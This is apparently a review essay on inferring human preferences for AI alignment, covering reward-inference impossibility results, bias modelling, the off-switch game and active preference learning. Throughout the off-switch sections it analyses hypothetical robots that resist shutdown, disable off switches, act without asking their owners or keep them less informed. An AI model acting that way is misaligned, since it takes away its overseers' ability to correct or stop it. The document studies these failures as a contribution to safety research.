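Every menu is the right one under some explanation. The fourth row also shows why we can't rule out any reward function, because any reward fits the behaviour if the planner ignores it.

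A machine can't make itself safe by choosing a cautious compromise, because the person's behaviour fits both a reward R and its negative, −R. Whatever the machine does, its shortfalls from the best possible result under R and under −R add up to the whole gap between the best and worst behaviour, so one of them must be at least half that gap. Watching the person in more environments, which would have helped in the market example, doesn't help here because all five explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment.

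### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right one

The usual scientific preference for the simplest theory that fits the data does not rule out odd explanations, such as a person who always picks the worse dessert. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the person's behaviour, so a program that produces the behaviour need be only slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair that fits it. A few more instructions turn that program into one for the second, third or fourth kind of explanation. For the second, they define a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. These three kinds of explanation are therefore among the shortest available. The fifth row is the first with two signs reversed, so its length is nearly the same.

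They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer. A sensible planner has to record the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake. People disagree about that between and within cultures, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The behaviour doesn't contain this information, so the program has to supply it.

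If the conjecture is false, simplicity might still favour the sensible explanation by a few instructions. That could matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one. But which explanation has the advantage depends on the programming language. If a language expresses maximising and minimising equally briefly, the first row has no advantage over the fifth. The proof assumes a "reasonable" language, one with short ways to reverse a sign or find the largest of several numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could rig a language to make the right answer the shortest.

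A machine that takes the reward out of its explanation and maximises it will do opposite things depending on the reward's sign. The argument doesn't undermine physics in the same way, because if a physicist reversed the sign of some quantity and adjusted every law that contains it, engineers would still build the same bridge. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes treating people as having desires in order to predict them from working out their preferences in order to satisfy them.

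So the machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree on when someone else is making a mistake. The most obvious assumption is that people choose fairly well. This rules out the third row, but it favours the second, in which the person never errs and simply wants cake in the evening. It also can't separate the first row from the fifth, because the person makes one mistake a day in both, so the machine also needs information about temptation to choose the first.

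Seeing how a person makes decisions internally would only partly help to infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob, who is very confident. She may want to win his money and call because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter him by losing and call because his confidence suggests that he has the better hand. An observer could tell which from her decision procedure, but only if they knew which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's confidence.

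### Accurate predictions, wrong preferences

Machine-learning systems usually learn by improving their predictions, and Steinhardt and Evans show how this can lead them to infer the wrong preferences. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but if it also wrongly predicts two days off, it scores 98, and the system favours the first model even though it is wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans point to a precedent in language modelling, where programs that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than programs that represented grammar.

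A shortcut to the goal would expose this mistake, because the wrong theory predicts that the person will ignore it. No such test exists for their other example, Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the risks, or convinced that he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in a wide range of circumstances, so following Steinhardt's earlier advice to test an inferred quantity in many situations wouldn't catch the error. People who doubt that Bob values smoking rely on what they know about addiction.

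In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers it a wide-open problem how to find even a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. The machine can already use the table to imitate the person perfectly. To do better than the person, it has to discard the parts of their behaviour that are mistakes, and more accurate prediction doesn't help identify those parts. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair", and he doubts that writing one is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

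He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doesn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company.

### Biases from a short list

Evans and colleagues supply the missing assumption as a short list of human weaknesses: random noise, false beliefs about which restaurants are open, and hyperbolic discounting, either by someone who foresees their own lapses or by someone who doesn't. Their algorithm infers a person's weaknesses and preferences together.

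Their doughnut shop example shows how much we can infer from one walk using such a list. Suppose someone values doughnuts at 6, divides the value of any meal by one plus the number of steps to it, and doesn't foresee giving in to temptation. They start 4 steps from the doughnut shop and 6 from the vegetarian café, and head for the café. Doughnuts are worth 6/5 = 1.2 to them at that point, so the café's value divided by 7 must be higher, which puts the café above 8.4. When they are 1 step from the doughnut shop and 3 from the café, they turn in for doughnuts. Doughnuts are now worth 6/2 = 3, so the café's value divided by 4 must be lower, which puts the café below 12. We can therefore infer that the person values the café at between 8.4 and 12, which is more than they value doughnuts, even though they chose doughnuts in the end.

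With less information about the walker, the machine can't draw such a definite conclusion, since the person may have preferred this doughnut shop to a nearer one, or not have known that the nearer one was open. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain a walk like this and 40 others to explain the long detour that avoids the doughnuts. In both cases, people's three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest, with temptation ranked below false beliefs and plain preferences. This is good evidence that the model's inferences about strangers are much like people's, but nobody checked either against a real walker's preferences.

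A perfectly rational walker would have gone to the café and shown only that it was worth more than 6. *Human irrationality* finds the same effect in other settings. In its simulated driving task, the machine watches a driver merge into traffic and has to identify which of four rewards the driver has. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching these drivers gave the machine half the information it needed to identify the reward, compared with almost none from the drivers who planned seven steps ahead.

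Noise can be informative for the same reason. A perfectly rational person who prefers cake takes it every evening, whether they value it 0.1 or 2 more than the alternative. A noisily rational person takes it on 52 percent of evenings if the difference is 0.1 and 88 percent if it is 2, so a long enough record shows how strong the preference is. The paper proves that in some environments perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while noisily rational behaviour reveals all of it.

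In the paper's tests on 20 small random environments, every bias except loss aversion made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, at one or more strengths. Many other strengths made inference harder, so this doesn't show that real people's biases help. The machine also has to know the bias. When it wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its estimate could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. It often did much better when it knew the kind of bias but not its strength.

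### Biases learned from data

Assuming a short list of possible biases does harm when the list omits the bias a person actually has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who misses a deadline after underestimating how long a paper would take. A machine that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

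Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn a person's bias from data instead of assuming it. They simulated twelve people moving through random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six were a perfect planner, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one and two hyperbolic discounters. The other six had the same habits plus random noise. To model how these people planned, the machine used a neural network that plans approximately and can adjust its method to fit the behaviour it was given.

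To get around the impossibility proof, the method assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. It also needed a second assumption, for which Shah and colleagues tried two options. In one, they gave the machine the true rewards behind 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. It learned the planner from those, then inferred the rewards behind the remaining 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that people are close to rational. They first trained the network to imitate simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

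The table shows the share of the available reward that the machine earned by acting on what it inferred, averaged over each group of simulated people.

| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, perfect rationality assumed | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, noisy rationality assumed | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Planner learned, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
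| Planner learned, starting from rationality | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Planner learned, with neither aid | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, near-perfect rationality assumed | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the gain. They base this on the perfect planner, where an exact calculation earned 98 percent and the learned planners about 87. Learning looks better in the full results, where the planner learned from known rewards did best overall. The exact calculation did well on people without noise, including most of the biased ones, but did very badly on noisy people because its assumption didn't fit them.

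The version with neither aid shows that a machine can predict behaviour well and still learn almost nothing about preferences. After the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72 percent of the perfect planner's moves, while no other method exceeded 64 percent. Yet the rewards it inferred were nearly worthless. It earned the same 2.6 percent with all twelve people, which suggests those rewards hardly depended on whom it had watched.

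Of the newer methods described earlier, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also depends on known rewards, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) depends on people being nearly right. Learning people's biases on some tasks and using them to infer what people want on others also requires the biases to be the same in both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

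### Asking the person

The natural source of known rewards is the person. If the dessert-eater says that they would rather have fruit both times, and means it, only the first of the five explanations is left. A complete record of their meals could not have ruled out the other four.

But the impossibility proof also covers what people say, because speaking is a behaviour. The planner in the fifth row could include a habit of saying the opposite of what one wants, so that a person who prefers cake asks for fruit. Christiano also has in mind a machine that listens to its user and asks clarifying questions. His table of everything a person would do includes their answer to every possible question, and he still thinks the problem is open.

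The machine therefore has to assume that people usually say what they want, as people assume of each other. It can partly check this by seeing whether a person tells the truth about things it can verify, such as what is in the fridge. It still has to assume that someone who is honest about those things is also honest, and well informed, about their own wishes.

People's honesty depends partly on how their answers will be used. If two housemates share a shopping machine that buys whatever has the most total value to them, the one who slightly prefers fruit has a reason to claim a strong preference. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) points out that the standard definition of a successful learning algorithm only requires it to learn accurately from truthful reports. The paper also requires that telling the truth be in the respondent's interest, and examines how many questions a learner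 needs to meet both conditions. Such a scheme gives people a reason not to lie, but it can't correct a wrong answer that they sincerely believe.

People can be wrong about themselves in systematic ways. Bob, for example, might say that he enjoys smoking because he is in denial about what it does to him. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values shift with the order of the questions and that people overlook some of their own biases. They therefore reject relying on a person's own assessment of how rational they are, whether or not a settled preference always exists.

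Experiments can't easily measure how often this happens. *Human irrationality* uses simulated people partly because their true rewards are known. Researchers could ask volunteers to report their own rewards and test whether a machine recovers them from behaviour. But if the reports were biased in a way the researchers hadn't allowed for, the machine would score better by reproducing the bias.

Steinhardt and Evans discuss giving more weight to choices people make after reflection, for example after consulting experts or trying the options. Bob's answer after a month without cigarettes and a talk with a doctor may well be better evidence of what he wants than his answer while lighting one. This approach also makes an assumption about psychology, though one that many people would accept. Steinhardt and Evans say that turning the approach into a practical and safe algorithm remains hard.

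How much a machine learns by asking again depends on why answers go wrong. Suppose it considers the first and fifth explanations equally likely and expects 5 percent of answers to be wrong. If the person says "fruit", the probability that they prefer it rises to 95 percent. If wrong answers are occasional slips, hearing "fruit" a second time raises the probability to 99.7 percent. But if one person in twenty always misreports what they want, the probability stays at 95 percent however many times the machine asks.

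## The off-switch game: when an uncertain machine should defer

A machine that interprets what people do and say must also decide whether to let them overrule its plans. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this decision, in which a robot has one action it could take on its owner's behalf. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the owner to either allow the action or switch it off. Acting at once represents every way of bypassing the owner, including disabling the switch.

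A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch even without an instinct for survival, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. The robot in this game instead tries to do what is best for its owner, isn't sure what that is, and treats the owner's use of the switch as evidence about it.

### What waiting is worth

Let U be the value of the action to the owner, and let switching off be worth 0. The owner knows U, but the robot has only beliefs about it. Acting at once has an expected value of E[U] under those beliefs. An owner who judges correctly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so waiting for the owner's decision is worth E[max(U, 0)].

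max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average can't be lower than E[U] or 0. When waiting is free and the owner judges correctly, deferring is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better on average if the robot assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it doing harm. The expected gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is the value of information for a question with two possible answers.

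Suppose a household robot is considering recycling a pile of old papers from its owner's desk. It assigns a probability of 0.7 that the owner wants them gone, in which case recycling them is worth +10, and 0.3 that the owner still needs them, in which case it is worth −20.

Acting: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Deferring: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is worth 6 more because the owner rescues the papers in the cases where they matter.

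Waiting is better than acting only because the owner's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5, less than the 1 from acting. An interruption unrelated to U gives the robot a mixture of acting and stopping, which can't be worth more than the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about what the owner wants and its belief that the owner is fairly good at choosing.

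### Mistaken owners and overconfident robots

An owner who glances at the pile may give the wrong answer. If this happens with probability e, the owner allows a good clear-out with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e

which falls to 1, the value of acting, at e = 0.46. This robot should wait even for an owner who is only a little more reliable than a coin toss.

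Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume noisy rationality instead of a fixed error rate, so their owner errs mostly when little is at stake. For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π is the probability that the owner allows the action, and dπ/dU is how sharply that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the owner overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the owner's sensitivity to how good the action is. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the owner intervened at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any belief and any pattern of error.

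If the robot has little doubt and the person errs often, it should ignore the switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

A robot can also be confident because its model is wrong. Suppose that on three earlier days the household robot announced that it was about to clear some papers, and nobody objected. It assumes that silence is nearly three times as likely if the owner wants such papers gone as if the owner doesn't, so its probability that the owner wants them gone rises from 0.7 to 0.98. But the owner was out on all three days, so the silences were not evidence and the probability should still be 0.7.

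| | Robot's probability is 0.70 | Robot's probability is 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting at once | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| Value of deferring, if free | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| Value of deferring, at a cost of 1 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Error rate above which free deferring is worse than acting | 46% | 4% |

With its inflated confidence, the robot expects to gain only 0.4 by asking the owner. If interrupting the owner carries a penalty of 1, it acts without asking. By the correct probability, asking is worth 6 and acting is worth 1, so the robot gives up 5. It also tolerates fewer mistakes by the owner. Even with no penalty for interrupting, it now prefers to act if it thinks the owner errs more than 4 percent of the time.

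Asking would have exposed the robot's mistake. If it had asked about ten such piles, the owner would have objected to about three. If the robot were right to expect objections 2 percent of the time, it would see three or more in ten less than once in a thousand tries, so this would be strong evidence that something was wrong with its model. But the robot doesn't ask, because under that model the questions aren't worth asking. The shopping machine that stopped asking about dessert after a thousand evenings had the same problem.

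Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who tries to prevent this by making every robot very unsure of what its owner wants. The robots became easier to correct but less useful. They were most valuable to customers when their uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. The loss of usefulness was greater when the robots had more actions to choose from, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't pick a sensible plan to propose.

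### Assistants that know something the owner doesn't

The original game assumes the owner knows everything relevant. But an assistant that has read the files or inspected the code may know things its owner doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find that such an assistant may do best by not asking, even when the owner reasons perfectly and both have the same goal.

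In the main example, a computer's owner wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has a piece of code that suits only one of the two versions, and it knows which. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
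| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the owner has to decide without knowing which code it is. Running it gives −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the owner stops it on 1.0 and lets it run on 2.0. Always waiting is therefore worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 overall. The two do better if the assistant runs the older code at once and waits only when it has the newer code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The gain comes from the top left cell, where an owner who couldn't see the code would have stopped something useful.

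An assistant that knows nothing beyond what the owner knows can always defer, and one that knows everything the owner knows never needs to. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues find that giving the owner more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always waits for the owner if the owner can see only the first digit. If the owner can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one of its two types of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send one more kind of message can also change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

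The owner doesn't lose from any of this as long as both sides follow the best joint plan, but real owners may not draw the right conclusion from an assistant's decision to wait. Garber and colleagues show that when owners ignore that signal, giving them better information can reduce the payoff, so the assistant has a reason to keep them less informed. From the outside, an assistant that skips a question because it knows more looks the same as the overconfident robot with the papers.

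### Obedience and inference

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys with one that infers its owner's preferences from a series of orders and decides each time whether to comply. If the inferring robot has a correct model and acts on its average estimate of the owner's preferences, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and better if the owner sometimes gives a bad order. In the long run it obeys only the orders that are best for the owner. Owners who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but it takes longer to learn their preferences because their orders are noisier.

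The advantage can disappear when the model leaves out something the owner cares about. For example, a robot can reach the door by three routes, of 5, 8 and 12 metres. The owner orders the 8-metre route because the shortest one crosses the rug. The robot's model of the owner's preferences includes only length, so the 5-metre route is best if the owner likes short routes and the 12-metre route is best if the owner likes long ones. No weight on length makes the 8-metre route the best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and never follows it.

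In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary, but eventually earned as much as possible. An extra feature gives the robot another way to explain an order, and with enough orders it learns that the feature doesn't matter. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, much as Freedman and colleagues advise assuming too many options.

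Whether a robot follows orders also depends on how it infers the reward function. It can use the maximum likelihood estimate, the reward function that makes the orders so far most probable, ignoring the robot's prior beliefs. Such a robot follows its first order if any reward function in its model makes that order the best one. A robot that averages over all its beliefs is better in theory, but it may overrule even a sensible first order. It also needs to know how noisy the owner's orders are, whereas the maximum likelihood robot acts the same whatever noise level it assumes.

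Milli and colleagues test for missing features by using this readiness to obey a first order. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of what its model recommends. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that had been its only order. It should have obeyed in nearly every case, so if it would often have refused, this suggests that its model lacks something, and it keeps obeying. The robot with the 8-metre route would fail the test quickly. In the simulations, robots with missing features did better when they used this test, and those with complete models did as well as they had without it.

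A trial period of this kind also helps against overconfidence, because the robot has to defer before it has calculated whether deferring is worthwhile.

### Errors that the robot can't see

The test detects orders that don't fit the robot's model, so it misses an error that makes every order look normal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes such an error in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot serves a reward that only the person knows. The robot's software confuses a good action with a bad one and records both under the same name. The owner always orders the good action. The robot predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but performs the bad action each time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores every order to shut down while its records show perfect agreement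 with the owner.

Carey's main example is a sign error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases, which reduces the expected value by 2.5. Even when giving the best possible orders, the person expects to lose about 1 by using the robot.

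An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to respond. The faulty robot compares a shutdown worth 0 with an action it values at 2 or more, so it carries on. It is still uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but that is the wrong thing to be uncertain about. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same failure, for instance by giving zero probability to the person's actual reward. A designer could rely on the off-switch result only if the robot were uncertain about everything that could matter, and no program can reason over all possible worlds and values.

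*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents the disagreement as a debate over whether shutdown that depends on inference is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug, as Carey does. Both sides' calculations are right, but Milli and colleagues are concerned with mistakes by owners and Carey with mistakes by programmers. Carey wants an off switch because it should still work when the rest of the design has failed.

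*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a robot might not defer even without a programming error. It may value learning but have no guarantee of learning people's actual preferences, or it may not value learning at all. The proof that deferring is never worse assumes that the agent maximises expected value. Agents that follow some other decision rules, including some that give extra weight to bad outcomes, can turn down free information.

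### When the robot has nothing left to learn

In the original game, the robot can learn about U only from what the owner does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, use those sources to learn about U and then decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, turned this possibility into a general objection known as the problem of fully updated deference.

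Suppose the owner of the papers errs 10 percent of the time, so that deferring is worth 7 − 1.3 = 5.7. The robot could instead disable its switch and study the owner's correspondence until it knows whether the papers still matter, which lowers the payoff by 0.5. It values this plan at 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, so it prefers the plan to deferring. If the robot reads the correspondence correctly, the owner is better off too. But if it would misread one bad case in five as a good one, the plan is actually worth 6.5 − 0.2 × 6 = 5.3, less than deferring. The robot can't take this into account because its model doesn't include such misreadings. After the study it is certain, and if the owner reaches for the switch, it attributes this to the owner's 10 percent error rate.

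An agent that expects to reach this point also has a reason to protect itself beforehand, because being switched off today would prevent it from acting once it knows what to do.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that has learned only a fragment of what people want. It aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but it isn't sure what that colour is. When people try to switch it off, pointing out that it might get the colour wrong, it asks them for their favourite colour. They honestly answer red, and the AI resists shutdown and carries on with red paperclips. Asking was useful, but the AI's model could only take in information about colour.

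The post also includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-devised the off-switch game. Russell replies that continuing to observe is itself an action people might object to, for example because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, so an uncertain machine should announce that plan too and let people stop it. He adds that the paperclip AI could only be sure of something so terrible if its designers had given every better possibility a probability of zero. If they had excluded the true reward but kept one that was 0.1 percent different, he argues, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had, far more than they could achieve unaided.

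Yudkowsky answers that the machine can stop asking while it is still uncertain. It does so once the expected benefit of further evidence is smaller than the expected loss from gathering it, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule that anyone can currently write down. A perfect rule would remove the need to stop the machine, but people still couldn't stop a machine whose rule contained a mistake.

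According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. The earlier cases show that it could, since a thousand evenings of cake made a machine more confident in its wrong conclusion about which dessert a person wanted. Russell is right that a small enough error in the final reward may hardly matter. But his 0.1 percent is a difference in how well things turn out, and Skalse and Abate's theorems show that a nearly correct model of behaviour doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward.

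Keeping the machine permanently uncertain about preferences isn't enough to make it keep deferring. Uncertainty makes a difference only while there is still something to find out, as a participant in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* concedes. If two of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations of the dessert-eater also predicted the same answer to every question, the machine would always be uncertain between them but have no reason to ask anything. It will keep deferring only if the person's decisions carry information that it expects to need and can't get in advance. But the more closely those decisions follow what the person wants, the more a capable observer can learn from them and then do without the person.

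New situations partly solve this problem. A household robot may always have something to ask, because it can't infer much about one pile of papers from its owner's answer about another, and people's wishes change. But asking more questions doesn't correct a robot that misinterprets the answers.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, replace the robot's abstract uncertainty with a model that learns from comparisons. In their example, a robot learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto, and its uncertainty shrinks as it goes from 8 comparisons to 30. They show that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is still somewhat uncertain, even when the person can't reliably tell similar recipes apart. Because the robot serves only one person, that person has no reason to lie, unlike the housemates who shared a shopping machine.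 They also study messages that are costly to send, and people who can't rank two options because they judge them by more than one standard.

### Obedience that doesn't depend on inference

A designer could instead make the robot obey a shutdown order whatever it has inferred. In Carey's example, this turns a losing game into a winning one. The person orders the safe action and, if the robot chooses the risky one anyway, orders it to shut down. Nine in ten robots don't have the fault and earn 1, while the faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9.

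The fix fails if the faulty robot can reach the risky action by a path on which nobody can order it to shut down, because it expects to gain by taking that path. Carey tries two remedies. One gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then the sound robots shut down too and nobody benefits. The other, called utility indifference, gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. The robot then has no reason to resist the order, but even a small advantage, such as a use for the button's parts, would make it avoid the button. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate module that programmers can verify, in a robot that has a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't build one.

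*The shutdown problem* (2024) gives a more general reason why this is hard. It proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when that means giving up other things they value.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) traces the difficulty to the use of a single reward. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, and researchers set out five requirements for this in 2015. The paper proves that no single reward function can guarantee all five in every problem of a certain class, which includes problems where the agent can tamper with its own rewards. It proposes using several rewards, ranked in strict priority. The agent first rules out any action that scores worse on safety, which covers its response to the off switch, and uses its task reward only to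 choose among the remaining actions. Because the ranking is fixed in the design, no expected benefit from clearing the papers could outweigh an order to stop, even if the robot is wrong about the papers. The robot must still recognise the order, and Carey's robot that confused two actions would not.

A robot that obeys unconditionally will obey its owner even when the owner is mistaken. To see how large the loss might be, suppose a designer makes the robot ask every time, and each question reduces the payoff by 1. If the robot's confidence of 0.98 is justified, asking is worth 8.8 and acting without asking is worth 9.4, so the rule loses 0.6 per pile. If the confidence comes from misread silences, the rule gains 5. The designer should therefore impose the rule if there is more than about an 11 percent chance that the robot's model is wrong in this way. The robot can't work this out itself,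 because its model sets that chance at zero.

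## Robots that choose their own preference questions

The household robot with the papers could only ask its owner whether to go ahead. A robot that designs its own questions can learn more from each answer, because it can show the person two ways of doing a job that differ mainly in what it is unsure about. But it designs the questions using its current model of the person, so an error in that model can affect both which questions it asks and how it interprets the answers.

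### Comparing two movements

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues developed this approach for tasks that people find hard to demonstrate, such as aggressive driving or moving a robot arm with many joints. People also struggle to score a movement numerically, so the robot asks them to compare two movements instead.

The robot describes each movement by a few features, such as how upright a coffee cup stays and how far it passes from a laptop. It assumes the person's reward is a weighted sum of these features and starts with a probability distribution over the weights. It generates two movements, shows them to the person and asks which is better. It updates the distribution based on the answer, usually by assuming noisy rationality, and uses the result to design the next pair.

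Sadigh and colleagues had the robot choose the pair whose answer should remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. In simulated driving, it learned the reward faster than robots that didn't choose their questions this way. But Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found that this rule gives its highest possible score to showing the same movement twice, although the answer reveals nothing. The rule favours questions whose answers are improbable on average under the candidate weights, and when the two movements are identical, each answer has a probability of only one half under every candidate. The rule works in practice because the search for the best pair usually stops at another pair that scores nearly as well.

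Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead:

I = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

Here w is a possible set of weights, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. A coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is sure to be given has none. H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The average is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. Some would remain because people don't always choose the option they prefer. So a good question is one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict.

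Suppose two candidates are equally likely and predict opposite answers, each with 90 percent probability. The robot considers both answers equally likely, so H(answer) is 1 bit. Under either candidate, the entropy of the answer is 0.47 bits, so the question yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both candidates instead give each answer a 50 percent probability, the robot is just as uncertain, but so is the person, and the question yields 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The volume rule gives both questions the same score.

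The difference matters when a robot is learning how fast to move. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, the person's preferred speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, and under the volume rule the robot asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. This splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. If a movement loses 1 unit of value for every metre per second above or below the preferred speed, that question yields about 0.007 bits. A choice between 2 and 8 splits the range at the same point and yields about 0.76 bits, about a hundred times as much.

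The robot picks one question at a time, which in the dessert example made it miss a worthwhile pair of questions. Choosing by information gain avoids this problem because, on average, an answer never becomes more informative when the robot already has other answers. Bıyık and colleagues use this property to prove that a robot choosing from a finite set of questions can gather 95 percent of the information in the best possible sequence by asking at most about three times as many questions. But the guarantee covers only information, which may not improve a decision, as the dessert example showed. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, also includes a regret rule, which aims to find the best behaviour rather than the exact weights.

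In four simulated tasks, information gain recovered the reward with fewer questions than volume removal did. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules on people, 15 in simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In driving and throwing, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. The researchers had asked participants to rank the features beforehand, which may have made their answers more consistent than an ordinary owner's.

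Both parts of the formula rely on the behavioural model. If the model puts the person's reliability at 90 percent but it is actually 60 percent, a question calculated to yield 0.53 bits yields only 0.03. The robot also multiplies its odds by nine after each answer when it should multiply them by 1.5. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person, and suggest learning that model for each user.

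### A wrong starting belief

One comparison can provide at most 1 bit of information, so a robot that starts with no idea of the weights may need many questions. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore start with demonstrations, which give the robot a rough idea of the reward, and refine it with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also starts with demonstrations, then uses information gain to choose the questions. The demonstrations come first so that the robot can ask about what they left unclear, but this means that errors in them can also affect which questions it asks.

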